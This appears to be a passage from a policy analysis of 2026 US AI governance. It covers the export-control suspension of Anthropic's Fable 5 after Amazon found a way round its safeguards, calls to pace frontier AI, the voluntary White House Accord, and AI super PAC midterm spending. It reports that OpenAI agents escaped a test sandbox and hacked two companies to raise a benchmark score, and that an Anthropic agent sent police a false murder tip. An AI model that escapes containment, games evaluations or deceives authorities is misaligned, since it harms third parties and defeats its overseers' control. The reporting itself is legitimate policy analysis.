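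Anthropic released two models on 9 June that share the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that there was a way round Fable's safeguards. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reported that, according to a person Politico cited, Jassy was answering a request for feedback. Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles met to decide what to do.

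On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, reportedly told them in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had phoned at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

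Anthropic received a formal directive at 5.21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

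Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. He cited a regulation against exports that foreign military intelligence might use, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but did not mention the flaw that Amazon had found, as Gizmodo noted.

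The legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation is about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's restriction covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Users receive only answers, not the model's weights or code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is that a determined foreign company can recover some of a model's ability from its answers, a process called distillation. But under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Biden's diffusion rule would have given the department an export category for model weights,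 but the department withdrew it.

A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick. They asked what his evidence was, whether he had followed the public process in the statute, and whether models still on sale had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later, which included the time limits on suspensions that Lutnick's letter lacked.

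The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic and the government never agreed in public about how serious the problem had been. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, Chinese hackers could still get the same help from Kimi after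 the directive.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Jimmy Goodrich, who studies technology and conflict at the University of California, told Reuters that the directive was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, The Straits Times reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

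The government based its case partly on Anthropic's conduct. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The speed of that fix suggests that officials could have asked for it without taking the model from everyone, though it also gives some support to their complaint that the company could have acted sooner.

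### Why opponents of licensing required a licence

Trump's order of 2 June does not endorse licences, but on 12 June his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement. The requirement was more precautionary than anything in Biden's order, because officials acted before anyone had reported harm and Anthropic could not resume sales to foreigners until it had satisfied them. The burden of proof therefore fell on the developer, as it does under the World Charter for Nature.

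An accelerationist can partly reconcile the two decisions. Licensing in advance slows every developer, whereas this directive responded to a specific warning about one product already on sale. That resembles the accelerationist preference for dealing with problems as they appear. But officials did not use that reasoning in choosing a remedy. A narrow response would have covered only the faulty safeguard, but the directive also covered Mythos 5, which Amazon's report did not concern.

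National security explains more of the order. The administration had always wanted faster AI for American dominance, and Vance had promised in Paris to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Officials who think that way have a reason to intervene when a model might help Chinese military intelligence, whatever they think of regulation. Their policy was inconsistent, since the same department had agreed in January to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

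Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles, who had wanted the stronger order in May, led the response in June. Sacks was no longer in a position to stop them, but he defended the directive in public, so it was more than a victory for one faction. Although he had opposed a standing review of all such models, he accepted an emergency measure against one of them.

The administration also had a quarrel with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection, and no published evidence proves one. Later events also suggest that spite was not the whole explanation. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6,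 to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no such quarrel with the administration, and he complained about "the government picking the customers".

Sacks had predicted that voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, and within a month it did, though through an older law and with his support. To get the restrictions on its models lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, as Lutnick put it in a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Lutnick also wrote publicly of working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

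Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process, but that this directive met neither condition. Anthropic had asked for regulation and was the first company to lose a product to it, whereas Andreessen would expect such a company to profit. Afterwards Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. If the government adopts that scale, smaller developers will have to meet a standard written by their largest competitors, as Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture predicts.

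## The calls to slow down and the White House Accord, September to December 2026

Three weeks after Anthropic put its model Fable back on sale, OpenAI disclosed a security failure of its own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Over the next four months, many people who build frontier models asked governments to help slow development. President Trump declined to require a slowdown, and on 29 September six companies instead signed a page of voluntary promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the term that Trump now wants officials to use for all AI.

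### What each appeal asked for

AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). These tools would let governments slow AI's work on building better AI if they ever needed to. This was less than the demand for a slowdown that some headlines reported. OpenAI backed the statement on the same terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman,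 OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defences.

Researchers at the Institute for Progress, which favours faster innovation, gave the employees qualified support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI is moving quickly towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or cause severe harm. They are also unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but still want governments to prepare, for instance by developing technology that lets countries check each other's compliance. They reject any measure that would put careful companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms.

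Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts that drew more than 125 million views, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system do what its developers intend, although he considered the risk from present models low (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

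Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and governments should make its competitors do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

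Amodei wrote in September because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown many agents cooperating on something nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing only once a dangerous system exists. Both arguments depend on developers using the extra time for safety work.

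Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Some Democrats in Congress wanted much more. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen said OpenAI should withdraw its latest model if it could not guarantee safety.

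### "Hoax" and "Trojan horse"

Trump responded on 14 September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he phoned a live event run by the All-In podcast, where Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the call on stage. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" (Basu 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). His main argument was the race with China, which he summed up as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

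Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them", which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, said existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely sufficient for now, and that companies were responsible for keeping control of their products. By that reasoning, a company that fears its own models can slow down without waiting for Washington. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

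The hoax charge does not fit Coxon, who believes his own warnings. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left Anthropic after four months, though employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He also criticised the company that supposedly stood to gain from his departure, though he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. His sincerity does not make him right, and Hubinger's 10 per cent figure is a personal judgment. Executives' motives are easier to question, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and midterm elections were close.

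The Chinese response resembled Vance's. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's appeal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments did reach a smaller agreement that month, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit.

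### Who would gain from the rules

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei wrote, which fits Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026) also notes this lead in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He had earlier dismissed Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda as self-serving, so this suspicion is not confined to accelerationists. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules. It also objects that METR, a non-profit evaluator that Amodei favours, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. That is a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators, but not to do without them.

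Most start-ups would escape the duties. Anthropic's proposed federal framework of June 2026 covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The cost could still be high for a company just above the threshold. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and the annual $200 million would be two-fifths of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million. Such a developer would need less evaluation, but its cost would not fall in proportion to its size.

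The effect of a speed limit depends on how Congress writes it. If developers had to wait only before using a model that advances the frontier to build its successor, the leader would slow down while Meta or Musk's xAI caught up. An equal wait for every large developer would preserve the leader's advantage. The capture argument is strongest against an agreement among the companies themselves, because they could all cut spending on training at once while customers waited longer for better models.

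In the summer, Hassabis asked White House officials to create an industry-funded body that would set standards and prevent harm, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Many executives liked the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang and Musk each told Trump that they did not. They worried about who would run the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not set it up, which frustrated some of his officials.

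Their worry was reasonable, since Meta and xAI were behind those three companies and might have had to follow standards written by their rivals. But none of the objectors was a small firm, and Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. The brokers' regulator also offers a partial remedy for capture, because its board must have more public members than industry ones and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Musk's position did not necessarily conflict with his endorsement of Amodei's appeal soon afterwards, because someone can want a slower race without wanting competitors to set its rules.

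Private arrangements also risk capture. In August the White House discussed a new voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. It did not publish the framework, and smaller laboratories complained, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A law would have been published, so companies excluded from the discussions could at least have read it.

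### Slowing down alone

The best evidence for Sacks's position is that Anthropic slowed down on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

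Economists explain the limit of such restraint with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would be better off cooperating. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another. If it alone waits six weeks, it loses half its lead, but if both wait, the lead is unchanged and both have six more weeks for safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's delay also does not reduce the danger from other companies' models.

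Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to wait together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. Sharing safety research is usually lawful, and Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. A joint limit on the pace of development is much riskier legally, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. No court has accepted that claim.

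Accelerationists have good reason to oppose the antitrust waiver, since competition drives the progress they value. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to wait would need no waiver, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making an agreement among themselves. If the government rejects both the waiver and a law, it cannot expect companies to slow down together.

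Sacks's liability argument has a similar gap. A company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to be careful. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it disappears if nobody survives to sue. The administration had also narrowed toolmakers' responsibility by cancelling the Rytr settlement. But after the Accord, the Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation under existing law into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers.

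### The 308-word Accord

Trump signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
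- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and accepted that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text.

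Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. No company has to stop a release because an auditor objects. Five of the six companies had gone further in Seoul in 2024, when they promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle add some legal pressure, because it can act against a company that deceives consumers about its public promises.

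The promise of an outside audit is more valuable, because California's SB 53 does not require one. On 3 December administration officials and the signatories agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The dates will let outsiders check whether a company has an auditor, but not the quality of the audit.

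### Self-policing and its critics

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Sacks wrote that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. Macron had made a similar case in Paris, but he used it to defend binding rules.

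David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that companies now measure the time between generations of models in weeks, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noted that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. Investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week, including panellists at an Andreessen Horowitz event, praised the hands-off approach, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

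An early test of the audit promise came in October, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. But Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and auditors who cannot talk freely to staff will miss things. Funding is also a problem. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that most evaluators are small non-profits and that nobody has decided who should fund them.

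Within two weeks of the ceremony, the administration wanted more than self-policing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder more than two months earlier. On 10 October the force told companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to make such reports.

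Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said on 12 October that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that he rejected a general slowdown because adversaries would carry on. His position evidently combined the accelerationist argument about China with support for considerable inspection.

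### Amodei's November plan and the Senate talks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress on 30 November for a law. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises his five proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

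Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict research, whereas the 90-day review that Sacks stopped in May would mainly have delayed sales. The waiting period would therefore slow AI development more, but it would also hurt a company in a close race more. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each 90-day wait would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile, and every generation of models would require a new wait.

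| | Accord, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026, with Trahan's November revision | Amodei's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Law, with fines of up to $10 million a day | Law |
| Outside checks | Company hires an auditor | Licensed body checks continually | Independent tests and evaluators inside the company |
| Unsafe model | Company fixes the problem | Commerce Secretary can suspend it | Government can block it |
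| AI that builds its successor | No specific rule | Disclosure and audits | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Stricter state laws | Unaffected | Remain in force | Remain in force in most areas |

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan regulatory capture. But Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. A firm seeking protection from challengers or lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Freedom Bunker quotes a better objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He argued that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The order to withdraw Fable in June shows that the worry is justified, though a statute with time limits and a right of appeal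 would constrain officials more than the old export law did.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposals but thinks companies could satisfy a duty to assess risk with paperwork. He also reports that laboratories have not yet given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

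At the start of December, senators from both parties were also discussing a federal power to block unsafe models. Josh Hawley's 2025 proposal for compulsory evaluation suggests some Republican support, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and have to avoid Trump's veto. Trump accepted in the Accord that Congress might one day turn the four layers of control into law, but those layers do not include a power to block models.

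## Political spending and the 2026 midterm elections

Supporters and opponents of a federal AI law both tried to influence who would vote on it. Two rival networks of super PACs together spent more than $115 million in the November 2026 midterms, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. One, Leading the Future, wants light-touch regulation and a single set of national rules. The other, Public First, wants stricter safeguards, and its largest known backer is Anthropic.

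### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it against candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. The method works largely through fear, because politicians who have seen a colleague lose may decide to avoid the subject. After Fairshake's spending in the 2024 elections, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of that spending, though Trump also wanted it.

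The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and planned to follow David Sacks's position on regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. It shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's election spending tracker at Citation Needed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Leading the Future passes the money to one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running advertisements in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

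The network promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Andreessen made both arguments in 2023. The network also wants a national framework to replace differing state laws. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws as such, and it supports the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models, in the weakened form Governor Hochul signed.

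Voters did not always hear these arguments. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for a House seat in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China", but never mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won the nomination. The advertisement was probably more persuasive to Republican primary voters than one about AI regulation would have been. Because it left AI out, Gober's victory gives no evidence that voters share his backers' view of AI.

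### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It copied its rival's structure, with Public First Action, a non-profit that can keep its donors secret, above one super PAC for each party and a third that supports both.

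Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election. The group can still spend more on campaigns as a result, because Anthropic's money can pay for its education work and free up other donations. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to the super PACs, and five of his employees at Anthropic gave about $2.2 million, according to the filings in Citation Needed's *Public First*. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Carson says its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

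| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $75 million in all | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| State AI laws | National rules should override them | Federal law may override them only if it is comprehensive |
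| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

The two groups disagree less about preemption than their advertisements suggest. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", overriding state law would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Molly White thinks the fight largely mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of Public First say Anthropic promotes rules that would help its business, and Leading the Future's donors likewise own shares in companies that would have to comply with those rules. Both groups have a financial interest in the outcome, so that interest is no reason to prefer either group's arguments.

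### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the software company Palantir, as its first target. Bores had written the RAISE Act, and in October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly win the seat. CNBC reports that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the version it later supported. An early advertisement said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

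Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First answered with about $15 million in his favour, and a super PAC founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million. On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, by 39 per cent to 35, and Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, came third with 11 per cent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

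A candidate who wrote an AI safety law lost to Lasher by four points after facing $8 million of attacks. The attacks may have changed the result, since the margin was small, but Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Hochul both endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, writes that observers had expected Lasher to win.

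Supporters of Bores say the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The published polls only partly support this. Len (2026), in *Alex Bores New York 12*, lists three from early 2026, after the advertisements had begun. Two put Bores at 11 per cent, including one paid for by Leading the Future, and the third, paid for by a pro-Bores group, put him at 20. He had risen a long way by June. But his own side was spending more than twice as much as his attackers, and many voters had presumably not chosen a candidate when the polls were taken, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the backlash.

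The result was not a vote against AI regulation either, because Leading the Future kept one supporter of AI rules out of Congress but another, Lasher, won. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them.

The group may have cared more about warning other politicians than about the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such committees are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". The spending could have deterred legislators without leaving evidence, since no filing would record that someone dropped an AI bill to avoid being treated as Bores was. There are reasons to doubt that it did. Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* in April that Fairshake's method needs defeats that nobody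 can explain away, and that a candidate who could raise money from the attacks would not provide one. Leicht sympathises with accelerationists and wants them to moderate their demands, so he is not criticising them as a safety advocate.

Later events support his view. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which it attributed to anger at its rival. According to Bloomberg, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the rival group's named donors, distanced himself from it in October. In his statement on primary night, Vlasto did not celebrate Bores's defeat and said only that the group would keep backing supporters of a national framework.

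### Why the win rates are not comparable

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won in November (85 per cent), with two races still undecided when it reported. Ten of the 17 that Public First backed won (59 per cent). Both groups claimed success.

Leading the Future's win rate is high mainly because it supported people who were likely to win anyway. Many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Fox News reported before the primaries that it was backing Trump-endorsed candidates in three Senate races in Republican states, and at least two of those candidates were clear favourites. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This strategy may have made sense, because a lobby gains access by befriending future members of Congress, and doing so costs less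 in a safe seat than in a close one. But it makes the 41 victories weak evidence of what the money achieved.

The group did poorly in competitive races. Its largest general-election effort was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans in close House races in North Carolina and Montana also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

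In a national swing to the Democrats, the party won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First was more exposed to the swing than its politics might suggest. In the federal filings that Citation Needed tallied, it had spent $22.1 million supporting candidates, including $13.2 million for Bores. Of the other $8.9 million, $6.5 million supported Republicans. One of them, Scott Singer in Florida, lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. Those filings cover much less than the $63 million that Public First says it spent, so the full division between the parties may differ.

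Both networks backed Kevin Hern, the favourite for a Senate seat in Oklahoma, so a victory for him would count for both and would not show which view of regulation did better. Winners also do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future's committees spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose and was then elected governor of Florida. Leading the Future also supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants federal guardrails and was one of its main beneficiaries, and Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models.

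The ten winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who supported AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. Accelerationists in Washington have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025 and will face both men in the House. Public First's help may not have decided either race, but the two men know far more about AI law than most of their colleagues.

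Spending on AI as an issue was also small compared with other election spending that year. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

### What voters told pollsters

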